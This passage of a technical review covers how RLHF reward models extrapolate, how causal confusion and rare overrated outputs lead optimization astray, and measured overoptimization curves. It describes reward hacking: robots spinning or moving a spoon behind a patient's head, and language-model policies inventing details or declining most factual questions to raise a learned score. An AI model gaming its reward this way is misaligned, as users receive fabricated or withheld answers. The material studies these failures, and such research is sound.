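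If the line has a positive slope, an optimizer can keep raising the score by moving along it. In the earlier example of answers with 100 to 300 words, if every extra 100 words adds 1 point, the line puts a 5,000-word answer 47 points above a 300-word one. The theorem does not cover transformers, the architecture of current language models. Most transformers rescale the representation to a roughly fixed size before the final weighted sum, which limits the score, but the limit may be far above the score of any good answer.

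Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found what looks like the opposite pattern in deep networks for images and text. They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted inputs, such as blurred photographs, sketches of familiar objects, and product reviews by new users. The more easily a simple classifier could tell the test inputs from the training inputs, the closer the predictions came to a constant. This constant was usually near the best prediction for a model that ignores its input, which with squared loss, for example, is the average training label.

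Kang and colleagues explained why a neural network's predictions on unfamiliar inputs depend mostly on the constants its layers add. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then adds a constant. Training tunes the weights to a small number of directions that matter for the training inputs. Unfamiliar inputs lie largely outside those directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants outweigh it.

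If a reward model's predictions moved towards the training average on outputs unlike its data, an optimizer would gain little by producing such outputs. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each possible action in an image-labelling task. The reward was 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong label, and 0 for abstaining. The average reward in training was −3.5 for each label and 0 for abstaining. As the images became noisier, the predictions moved towards these averages, and the system abstained more often.

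RLHF reward models may not score unfamiliar outputs so cautiously. Kang and colleagues did not test the pairwise comparison loss, which depends only on score differences, so no single constant score minimizes it. Even if the scores of unfamiliar outputs level off, they could do so below or above the scores of good familiar answers. Training would steer the policy away from unfamiliar outputs in the first case and toward them in the second, although the reward would stop rising once the scores leveled off.

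Two of the exceptions Kang and colleagues report matter for reward optimization. When they altered images of digits with an algorithm designed to increase the classifier's loss, its predictions moved away from the constant and its internal signals grew. Another network that estimated people's ages from photographs predicted higher ages as the researchers added speckled noise, perhaps because it treated uneven texture as wrinkles.

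These exceptions suggest how both patterns can hold. Most unfamiliar inputs only weakly activate the features a network uses, so its predictions stay near a constant. But an input that strongly activates one of these features can get an extreme prediction, and a search for high scores favours such inputs. The analogy to RLHF is imperfect because the algorithm that altered the digits could change every pixel directly, while RLHF can change only the probabilities of texts.

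### Causal confusion

A feature can predict raters' choices in the data without being a reason for them. A model's reliance on such a feature is called causal confusion, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it reward confusion when it occurs in reward learning. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested for it in three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

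Each task had a known true reward. The researchers trained an expert policy on it, generated runs of varying quality by adding random actions, and labelled pairs of runs according to the true reward. They fitted a small neural network to 52,326 of these labelled pairs, then trained one new policy on the learned reward and, for comparison, another on the true reward.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on held-out pairs | Success rate of policy trained on learned reward | Success rate of policy trained on true reward |
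|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward rated the worse policy higher in all three tasks, so weak optimization does not explain these failures. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward, and the better policy scored 124. Their true rewards were −27 and 129.

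In the feeding task, the true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth, but the reward model had learned to favour a lower signed difference between their positions. The two measures agree when the spoon approaches from the front, as it did in most training runs. Behind the mouth, the signed difference becomes negative and keeps falling, so the learned reward encouraged the robot to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The learned reward continued in a straight line past the mouth, where the true reward bends. Xu and colleagues would predict this for a network with data mostly on one side, and this reward model used a close variant of ReLU units.

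In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. Joint speed has no direct effect on the true reward, but the two were slightly correlated in the training data, and the learned reward rose slightly with speed. At the speeds in the training runs, this small bonus hardly affected the ranking. The optimized policy reached much higher speeds, and there the bonus outweighed everything else in the learned reward.

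More labels on the same runs would probably not have helped much. The number of comparisons, 52,326, is exactly the number of pairs that 324 runs can form, which suggests that the comparisons covered only a few hundred distinct runs. In the reaching task, the data did contain some evidence against the false features, since removing the irrelevant inputs slightly improved held-out accuracy. Removing them also drastically improved the policy. This remedy did not work in the feeding task, because the signed difference comes from an input that the reward model needs.

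In the scratching task, neither more data nor a larger network produced a good policy. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues gave the reward model an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch. The original inputs already contained enough information to infer this, but the model did not learn to do so from the comparisons.

### What pretraining contributes

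The robots' reward models started from random weights and learned every useful feature from the comparisons. A pretrained language model already has many such features, so a reward model built from one may make fewer errors.

*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes this advantage with a graph of responses. Each comparison links two responses. Pretraining adds links between responses whose rewards tend to vary together across the reward functions that fine-tuning could produce, for example because the responses have similar meanings. Uncertainty about the reward difference between two responses accumulates along the path of links between them.

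Suppose raters compared $a$ and $b$, and the estimated reward difference between them has a standard error of 0.5. Nobody has compared $c$ or $d$, but $c$ resembles $a$ and $d$ resembles $b$. The rewards of $a$ and $c$ typically differ by 0.3, and those of $b$ and $d$ by 0.4. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between $c$ and $d$ is $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.3^2+0.4^2}$, or about 0.7. Similarities like these could also connect the 300 separate pairs per prompt in the dataset of Aouad and colleagues.

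Most new answers to ordinary prompts probably resemble many of the compared ones, so a pretrained reward model may extrapolate well in most directions. Qiu and colleagues prove that the learned reward differences converge to the true ones, but they assume that the uncertainty vanishes for every pair of responses as the dataset grows. They also assume that the trained reward model makes nearly optimal inferences over the graph linking responses. A real model could have misleading links. For example, a confident falsehood may closely resemble a confident truth, and the reward model may score both highly.

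The graph also suggests which responses to compare. Qiu and colleagues generated responses that share an opening and then branch, so that the comparisons overlap more. The resulting policies won an average of 65% of contests against policies from standard methods across three language tasks.

Pretraining can also give a reward model preferences that did not come from the raters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. They had each reward model score individual words as answers to prompts about the best or worst thing ever. For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about success and ability higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about love and friendship lower. The differences were medium-sized.

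Christian and colleagues cite earlier work comparing two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one based on Llama gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom", and the one based on Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love". The underlying language models show the same tendencies in the probabilities they give to these words, even before instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on identical data from both starting points, varied the source and amount of data, and found the difference "surprisingly durable".

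These results show that two reward models can learn from the same raters and still score an unusual output differently because of their base models. They do not show misgeneralization, because neither "Freedom" nor "Love" is a wrong answer. Larger models do not seem to remove the difference. In all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma chat models, Llama favoured "Freedom" over "Love" relative to Gemma, and the gap generally grew with model size.

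### Accuracy on other datasets

The training procedure can also affect extrapolation when the data and the pretrained model stay the same. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a way to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy under the RLHF objective. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)} + c(x),$$

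where $c(x)$ is the same for all outputs to a prompt. Every policy therefore has an implicit reward. DPO inserts this expression into the comparison loss, where $c(x)$ cancels, and adjusts the policy until its implicit reward fits the raters' choices.

Lin and colleagues compared implicit and explicit reward models in five settings where the test data differed from the training data. In three, they trained on one public preference dataset and tested on five others. In another, the prompts were of the same kind but a different language model wrote the responses. In the remaining setting, models trained on summaries of Reddit posts scored summaries of news articles.

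In the three settings that used several public datasets, explicit and implicit reward models both averaged about 77% accuracy on held-out pairs from their own training dataset. On the other datasets, the explicit models averaged 66.3% and the implicit ones 63.5%. Guessing would give 50%, so the explicit models lost about two fifths of their advantage over chance and the implicit ones about half. Across all five settings, Lin and colleagues report an average gap of 3% between the two kinds of model and a maximum of 7%.

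This gap also affected the resulting policies. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward model to label new outputs for two further rounds of DPO. The policy trained on the explicit model's labels beat GPT-4's answers 13.9% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the other policy.

Lower accuracy on another dataset does not always mean worse generalization, because some datasets contain harder pairs. Comparing several reward models on the same test pairs avoids this problem. The next table gives this comparison for explicit reward models based on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's judgments of answers from several language models, Arena contains users' votes between chatbots, and HH-RLHF contains human judgments of conversations with an AI assistant.

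| Training data | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Accuracy on Arena | Accuracy on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 74.4% | 58.0% |
| Arena | 66.2% | 74.1% | 54.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 67.4% | 70.4% |

The model trained on UltraFeedback generalized well to Arena, predicting its votes as accurately as the model trained on Arena did, even though UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4 rather than people. UltraFeedback's size may have helped, since it has about 15 times as many comparisons as Arena. On HH-RLHF, the UltraFeedback model did 12 points worse than the model trained on HH-RLHF, and the Arena model did little better than chance. Some of this drop may come from differences in what the datasets' raters valued, which would not count as misgeneralization.

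Newer training methods can improve accuracy on unfamiliar data, but not uniformly. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) reports that ordinary scalar models tend to overfit their training distribution, though they fit it better than generative reward models, which write out a judgment. A model that wrote out its reasoning and then gave a scalar score had the best overall accuracy on two benchmarks unlike its training data, RM-Bench (82.8%) and PPE Correctness (72.1%).

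*RM-OPD* (2026) trained generative reward models in three specialist domains and tested them on other domains. On a set of chat comparisons, the starting model scored 59.4%. Standard reinforcement learning on a mixture of the three domains lowered this to 58.1%, while the paper's new method raised it to 61.0%. But on pairs of creative texts, the new method scored lower than the standard one, 65.0% to 67.7%.

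### Reworded and altered outputs

An output can be unfamiliar to a reward model even when it comes from a familiar domain. *reWordBench* (2025) made small changes to the texts in RewardBench, such as paraphrasing them, that should not affect which answer is better. All the top reward models it tested proved brittle. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, reports large drops in accuracy. Language models wrote some of the paraphrases, and the researchers checked only a small number by hand, so some changes may have altered the meaning.

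The brittleness comes partly from how developers train reward models. *reWordBench* found that regularization, an extra term in the training objective, made reward models more consistent under these changes. Policies trained with the more robust reward models also produced better outputs, according to automatic judges.

A reward model can also fail to react to a change that matters. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested two process reward models, which score the steps of a mathematical solution, by replacing the question with one the solution did not answer. One model sharply lowered its score, but the other kept its score high, so the failure is not an unavoidable result of extrapolation.

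### Average accuracy and the worst directions

A reward model can fail completely on a group of outputs, like the overrated answers in the earlier example, if the group is too rare to affect its average accuracy much. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns of such systematic failures on particular kinds of prompts and for minorities of raters. Testing each group separately would reveal the failure, but only if someone had thought to include the affected group.

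The reward model can also have an error that is small for nearly every pair of texts and large only when they differ in one particular direction. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of 4,096 features, about as many as an eight-billion-parameter language model typically uses to represent a text. The reward model's weights are the true weights plus an error vector, which is a quarter as long as the true weight vector and at right angles to it. If the features of two texts differ in a random direction, the reward model ranks the pair correctly 92% of the time.

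The true reward, however, does not change in the direction of the error, while the learned reward rises a quarter as fast as it does in the best direction. Two random texts typically differ along this direction by only about 1/64 of their total difference, so a test on random pairs would not single it out. Joint speed in the reaching task was such a direction. Tien and colleagues found that some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

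Finding the directions in which a reward model errs most takes a deliberate search. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) repeatedly rewrites pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, using the model's gradients to choose which words to change. The search stops when the preferred answer no longer scores higher, or after 15 rounds. The share of pairs it reverses measures how easily an adversary could fool the model, not how often ordinary rewording would. A failed search does not rule out an error, since a longer search or a different kind of edit might find one.

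## How optimization finds the reward model's errors

Optimizing for high scores in RLHF also finds the reward model's errors, because an output can score highly either by being good or by being overrated. Suppose a reward model overrates one in a thousand of the reference policy's outputs by 1 point and underrates another one in a thousand by the same amount. These errors cancel in the average score. Optimization then makes the overrated outputs more common and the underrated ones rarer, so the average score becomes too high.

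The damage from optimizing against a reward model's errors depends on the kind of error. Small random errors on every output waste part of the optimization, while large errors on a few rare outputs can ruin the policy.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes how random errors affect decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of each option and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the recommended option is too high on average, because an overestimated option is more likely to be recommended.

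With three equally good options and independent normal errors, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and with 10,000 options by about 3.9. If a prompt had 10,000 equally good answers and a reward model scored each with independent noise, the top answer would score far higher than a typical one without being any better. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of options. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which studies best-of-n sampling, uses the classical upper bound of $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations for $N$ options, which is 4.3 for 10,000 options and only 6.1 for 100 million.

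The overestimate shrinks when some options really are better than others, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first reported. According to their 2007 correction, an analyst choosing among three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates its value by 0.54 on average, compared with 0.22 in the original article.

Picking the wrong one of several equally good answers costs nothing. When answers differ in quality, noise costs part of the possible gain. Suppose the true rewards of 10,000 answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds independent noise of the same size. The top-scoring answer then scores about 5.4 points above the average, and half of that is real. Its true reward is about 2.7 above the average, whereas a perfect reward model would have found an answer 3.9 above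 it. In general, the real share of the gain is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same share for systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best. It also calculates that a change that lowers quality by 1 point will still appear to be an improvement 16% of the time if the measurement has a standard deviation of 1 point. In those cases, the average measurement error is 1.53 points.

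In the example with 10,000 answers, noise makes optimization less efficient but never harmful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* proves that if the true reward and the noise are independent and both normal, the expected true reward always rises with the learned reward. The optimizer's curse in this simple form therefore explains why a policy's gains are smaller than its scores suggest, but not overoptimization, in which true reward falls. Overoptimization requires errors that grow faster than the true reward among the highest-scoring outputs. This could happen if the noise is occasionally very large, or if the reward model is systematically wrong about outputs unlike its training data.

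Systematic errors are also harder to detect. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes splitting a preference dataset in half and fitting a reward model to each half, one to train the policy and the other to test it. If the two models' errors were independent, the test model would give an unbiased estimate of the policy's quality. But models built from the same base and kind of data may share errors, such as favoring longer answers. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) finds that splitting the data this way cannot rule out spurious gains unless the models are well specified and completely unregularized, and neural reward models rarely meet both conditions.

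### A rare set of overrated outputs

An error too rare to affect test accuracy can still matter greatly after optimization, as the earlier example of overrated answers showed. To see how much optimization this takes, suppose that, for some prompt, a set $S$ of outputs has total probability 0.001 under the reference policy. The true reward is 0.5 for outputs outside $S$ and 0 for outputs in $S$. The reward model correctly gives 0.5 outside $S$ but gives 1 inside it.

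The reward model's average error on the reference policy's outputs is 0.001. But a policy that maximizes the learned reward without restriction produces only outputs in $S$, so its true reward is 0. Best-of-n sampling picks an output in $S$ whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^n$, or 63% for $n = 1{,}000$.

With a KL penalty, it follows from the earlier formula for the best policy that the odds of an output in $S$ are

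$$\frac{\pi(S)}{1-\pi(S)} = \frac{0.001}{0.999}\; e^{0.5/\beta},$$

where 0.5 is the difference in learned reward between outputs inside and outside $S$.

| Optimization | Share of outputs in $S$ | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best of 100 | 9.5% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.2$ | 1.2% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
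| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 13% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.05$ | 96% | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The change is abrupt because the penalty weight $\beta$ appears in an exponent. Halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises $e^{0.5/\beta}$ from about 148 to about 22,000. A developer who found $\beta = 0.1$ acceptable would have little warning of what happens at 0.05.

A short formula shows when optimization turns harmful. As $\beta$ decreases, the best policies trace a path away from the reference policy, and along this path

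$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(r^*, \hat r).$$

True reward rises while the true and learned rewards are positively correlated on the policy's current outputs, and it falls once the correlation is negative. In the example, the covariance is $-0.25\,\pi(S)\,(1-\pi(S))$. This is about −0.00025 at the reference policy, too small to notice, and −0.0625 when half the outputs are in $S$. If the other outputs also differed in quality and the reward model ranked them correctly, the covariance would be positive at first, and true reward would rise before it fell.

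*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three outputs. Learned reward and true acceptability are positively correlated under the initial policy, but the least acceptable output has the highest learned reward. That output has a probability of 2% under the initial policy, and strong optimization concentrates probability on it.

More comparisons would correct the error in the example, provided that the reward model can distinguish $S$ from other outputs. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons contains about two outputs from $S$, but one of 100,000 contains about 200, and raters would prefer the alternative in roughly 62% of those cases. If raters have probably never seen any output from a set, the set's probability must be below about one divided by the number of comparisons. Rarer sets are harder for the policy to reach, since a policy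 that produces only outputs in $S$ has a KL divergence of at least $\log(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(S))$. This lower bound is 6.9 for a probability of one in a thousand and 13.8 for one in a million. So if rare unseen outputs are the main danger, the amount of optimization that is safe with a given reward model should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of overoptimization in 2022, using models based on GPT-3. Their gold-standard reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its labels had between 3 million and 3 billion. They optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each of these trained models, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, usually without a KL penalty. The reward from the gold model first rose and then fell, while the reward from the trained model kept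 rising.

They described the curves in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gain in gold reward was approximately

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\beta$ is a fitted constant, unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty, and both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. A larger $\alpha$ makes the gold reward rise faster at first, and a larger $\beta$ makes the curve turn down sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results for up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted results for up to 60,000 samples well.

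The formulas also give the point at which the policy would become worse than it was before optimization. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve does so at $e$ times the distance of its peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. So a developer who stops somewhat past the peak still has a better policy than at the start.

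More data and larger reward models both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Above that, more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved results, while training four times on the same comparisons did not. The constant $\beta$ fell smoothly as reward models got larger. There was weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs were equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss through their size or their data.

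In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger policy did not exploit the reward model more than a smaller one. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between learned and gold reward was nearly the same for both. The researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimize faster. They tested only two policy sizes, so the result is weak evidence about much larger policies.

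They attribute the downturn mainly to the reward model's errors outside its training distribution, such as rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They also caution that their policies were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, so the curves may not hold for policies that can.

Methods without a separate reward model produce the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Policies that were smaller or had to stay closer to the reference policy had less capacity, and they relied more on simple features such as length.

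### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer reward models can still fail under mild optimization. *APLOT* (2025) applied best-of-n sampling to answers from Qwen2.5 models, using 300 prompts unlike the training data. When several standard reward models were used to select answers from the seven-billion-parameter model, the gold reward stayed flat or fell once the KL divergence exceeded 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 19 answers. With the study's own reward model, trained with a different loss, the gold reward rose steadily over the whole range.

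Overoptimization depends on how well the reward model agrees with the gold-standard model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained policies on three reward models that agreed with the gold model on 73.6%, 85.7% and 95.2% of 5,000 test pairs. Overoptimization was most visible with the least accurate reward model. The reward models also differed in size or training, so accuracy may not be the only cause.

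*Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models* (2025) varied the amount of preference data used to train models that generate the movements of several agents at once. With little data, performance got worse as the models moved away from the reference model. More data gave better results at the same KL divergence from the reference model, although performance still declined if training went further.

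Aouad and colleagues measured this relation for language models. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ sampling reached with $n$ up to 8,192. The peak gain grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If this trend continues, improving again by as much as the increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons did would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest reward models, a curve in $\log M$ fitted about as well and would put the number at 150 million, which is still far more than human raters could supply.

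Their theoretical explanation treats the reward of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Raters who make $M$ comparisons see at most $2M$ responses, and the data give no information about any other. The expected gain can therefore be no larger than the expected advantage of the best response among those seen. A limit $K$ on the KL divergence caps the gain separately, which gives

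$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a KL divergence of about $\log(pM)$, more optimization brings no further benefit and risks overoptimization. The rare-set example led to the same logarithm.

This bound limits how much a policy can gain but does not imply that true reward will fall. If the reward model in this theory scores each response by its average true reward given the data, the learned and true rewards of every policy are equal in expectation, and the optimizer's curse disappears. A response that raters never saw gets the average score. Trained reward models don't reliably score unfamiliar outputs this way.

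Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested how much of the learned gain is real. They trained policies of one to two billion parameters, based on Qwen and Llama models, against reward models of similar size. A Qwen and a Llama reward model had learned from the same pool of comparisons and had the same held-out accuracy, 79.8%. The gold reward was the average score of two larger reward models. All scores were rescaled to a common unit, so the unreal share of the gain is

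$$1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in learned reward}}.$$

After 600 steps of reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty, this share was between 41% and 66%. In one run Wang, Du and colleagues describe in detail, it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end. Independent normal noise would keep the share constant, so the increase suggests that the reward model got worse on the outputs the policy moved towards. The gold reward mostly levelled off and ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak, which they attribute to the KL penalty. It fell further in an exploratory run with a looser penalty than in runs with tighter ones.

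They then asked the policies factual questions and questions about things that do not exist, such as invented studies and towns.

| Policy | Reward model | Unreal share of gain | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before RL) | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 35% | 10% | 97% |
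| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (before RL) | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The two reward models were equally accurate but pushed the policies in opposite directions. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, even when the details were made up. The Llama reward model came to give higher scores to responses that explain how to look something up, so the policies trained on it largely stopped answering. The average gold reward doesn't show this damage, because it is measured on general prompts and stays near its peak. On factual questions, the Llama policy trained on the Llama reward model became far worse than it was before optimization.

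### Hackable rewards

A theorem from 2022 is sometimes taken to show that such failures are inevitable. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is impossible for a policy to improve on one reward while getting worse on another. Let $V^*(\pi)$ and $\hat V(\pi)$ be the expected true and learned rewards of a policy $\pi$. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

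$$\hat V(\pi') > \hat V(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad V^*(\pi') < V^*(\pi).$$

Two rewards are unhackable if they rank no pair of policies in opposite orders. Such a pair is called an inversion here. Unhackability is uninteresting when the rewards are equivalent, meaning they put all the policies in the same order, or when one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value.

The theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions, and to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy close enough to it. On such a set, two nontrivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. The set of all policies and the set of policies whose expected reward is within some margin of the best both contain an open set. The set of policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy does too, if the reference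 policy gives every output some probability.

The reason is that expected reward is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action or, for a language model answering one prompt, in the probabilities of its outputs. Each reward therefore increases fastest in one fixed direction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which extends the result beyond rewards, uses these directions to make the argument. Unless the two rewards increase fastest in the same direction, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. Such a change is always available in an open set of policies, which allows small changes in every direction.

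Unhackability is an extremely strict condition. Suppose a prompt has three outputs with true rewards 1, 0.6 and 0, and the reward model gives them 1, 0.5 and 0. It ranks every pair of outputs correctly. Yet a policy that produces the best output 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time has a higher learned reward than one that always produces the middle output (0.55 versus 0.5), but a lower true reward (0.55 versus 0.6). For this prompt, only a reward model that matched the true reward exactly, up to a constant and a positive scale factor, would avoid every such inversion. We can't expect an exact match from a model fitted to finite, noisy data, so Skalse, Howe and colleagues are right that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable".

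Finite sets of policies are an exception. For almost any finite set and any true reward, some nontrivial reward is unhackable but not equivalent to the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that may clean any combination of three rooms, where the true reward is 1 point per clean room. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never scores a combination above one with more clean rooms. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. If the robot could also clean a room with some probability, even the two-room reward would be hackable, because it would score a 90% chance of cleaning the attic above certainly cleaning the kitchen.

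*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes a small correction to the original theorem about finite sets, which holds only if the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. With only two different policies, for example, a nontrivial reward must prefer one of them, so two nontrivial rewards either agree completely or contradict each other. Even with this correction, the theorem guarantees only that some unhackable reward exists, not that a reward model fitted to comparisons will be one, even if the developer only chooses among a few saved versions of a policy.

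### Which errors training reaches

An inversion involves two policies, but training may never move from the better one to the worse. In the example with three outputs, optimization never exploits the inversion because the true and learned rewards rank the outputs in the same order. Their covariance stays positive along the path of KL-penalized policies, so true reward rises throughout, and the final policy produces the best output. Skalse, Howe and colleagues caution that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing imperfect, hand-designed rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

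Some later accounts are less cautious. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls overoptimization "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes reward hacking as the inevitable consequence of optimizing a compressed version of human values. The measurements support the claim that gains in learned reward usually exceed gains in true reward, but not that true reward must fall, since in several of these studies it kept rising or levelled off within the range tested.

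The search method affects which errors matter. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares several methods in a small model with a handful of outputs, where every quantity can be calculated exactly. When the reward model overrated rare bad outputs, optimizing the whole distribution first raised true reward from 0.31 to 0.67 and then lowered it to 0.40. Selecting the best of many samples raised it to 0.68 and then lowered it towards 0.10. Optimizing within a restricted family of policies ended at 0.60. But when the largest overestimate was the same size and on an output that was already common, optimizing within the restricted family also exploited it, and true reward dropped to 0.04.

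Reinforcement learning can increase the probability only of outputs it samples, or of outputs similar to them. Each run by Wang, Du and colleagues sampled 307,200 outputs. If the policy had stayed the same, a set of overrated outputs with a total probability of one in a billion would probably not have appeared in any run. But the policy can reach such outputs gradually if each step towards them raises the score. Formatting seems to have spread this way. In the Qwen policy trained on the Qwen reward model, formatting accounted for none of the unreal gain at step 100 and 35% at step 600. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 256 outputs from the initial policy did not exploit formatting.

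An error can also persist without being exploited. Both reward models scored responses that adopted a user's wrong answer about the same as responses that did not, although the gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower for the responses that adopted it. The policies' tendency to follow wrong suggestions hardly changed during training, because following them did not raise the reward model's score.

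## Keeping the policy where the data are

A developer cannot remove errors that nobody has found, but can stop the policy from moving too far towards outputs that are rare in the data. How well this works depends on the measure of distance. The KL divergence, the usual choice, gives little protection against a rare set of overrated outputs. The chi-squared divergence gives much more because it grows with the probability ratio rather than its logarithm.

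### The coverage bound

Let $e(x,a) = \hat r(x,a) - r^*(x,a)$ be the reward model's error on an output. If the comparisons come from the reference policy, fitting can make the average squared error small on that policy's outputs. After training, what matters is the average error on the outputs of the new policy $\pi$. The two averages differ in how much weight each output gets, so we can convert one into the other with the probability ratio $w = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

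$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[w\,|e|\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^2]}.$$

The second step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The first factor depends only on the policy and the second only on the reward model. Writing $C(\pi)$ for $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w^2]$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| \le \sqrt{C(\pi)\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^2]}, \qquad C(\pi) = 1 + \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

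where $\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[(w-1)^2]$ is the chi-squared divergence. $C(\pi)$ is the policy's coverage coefficient. It equals 1 for the reference policy and grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that the reference policy seldom produces.

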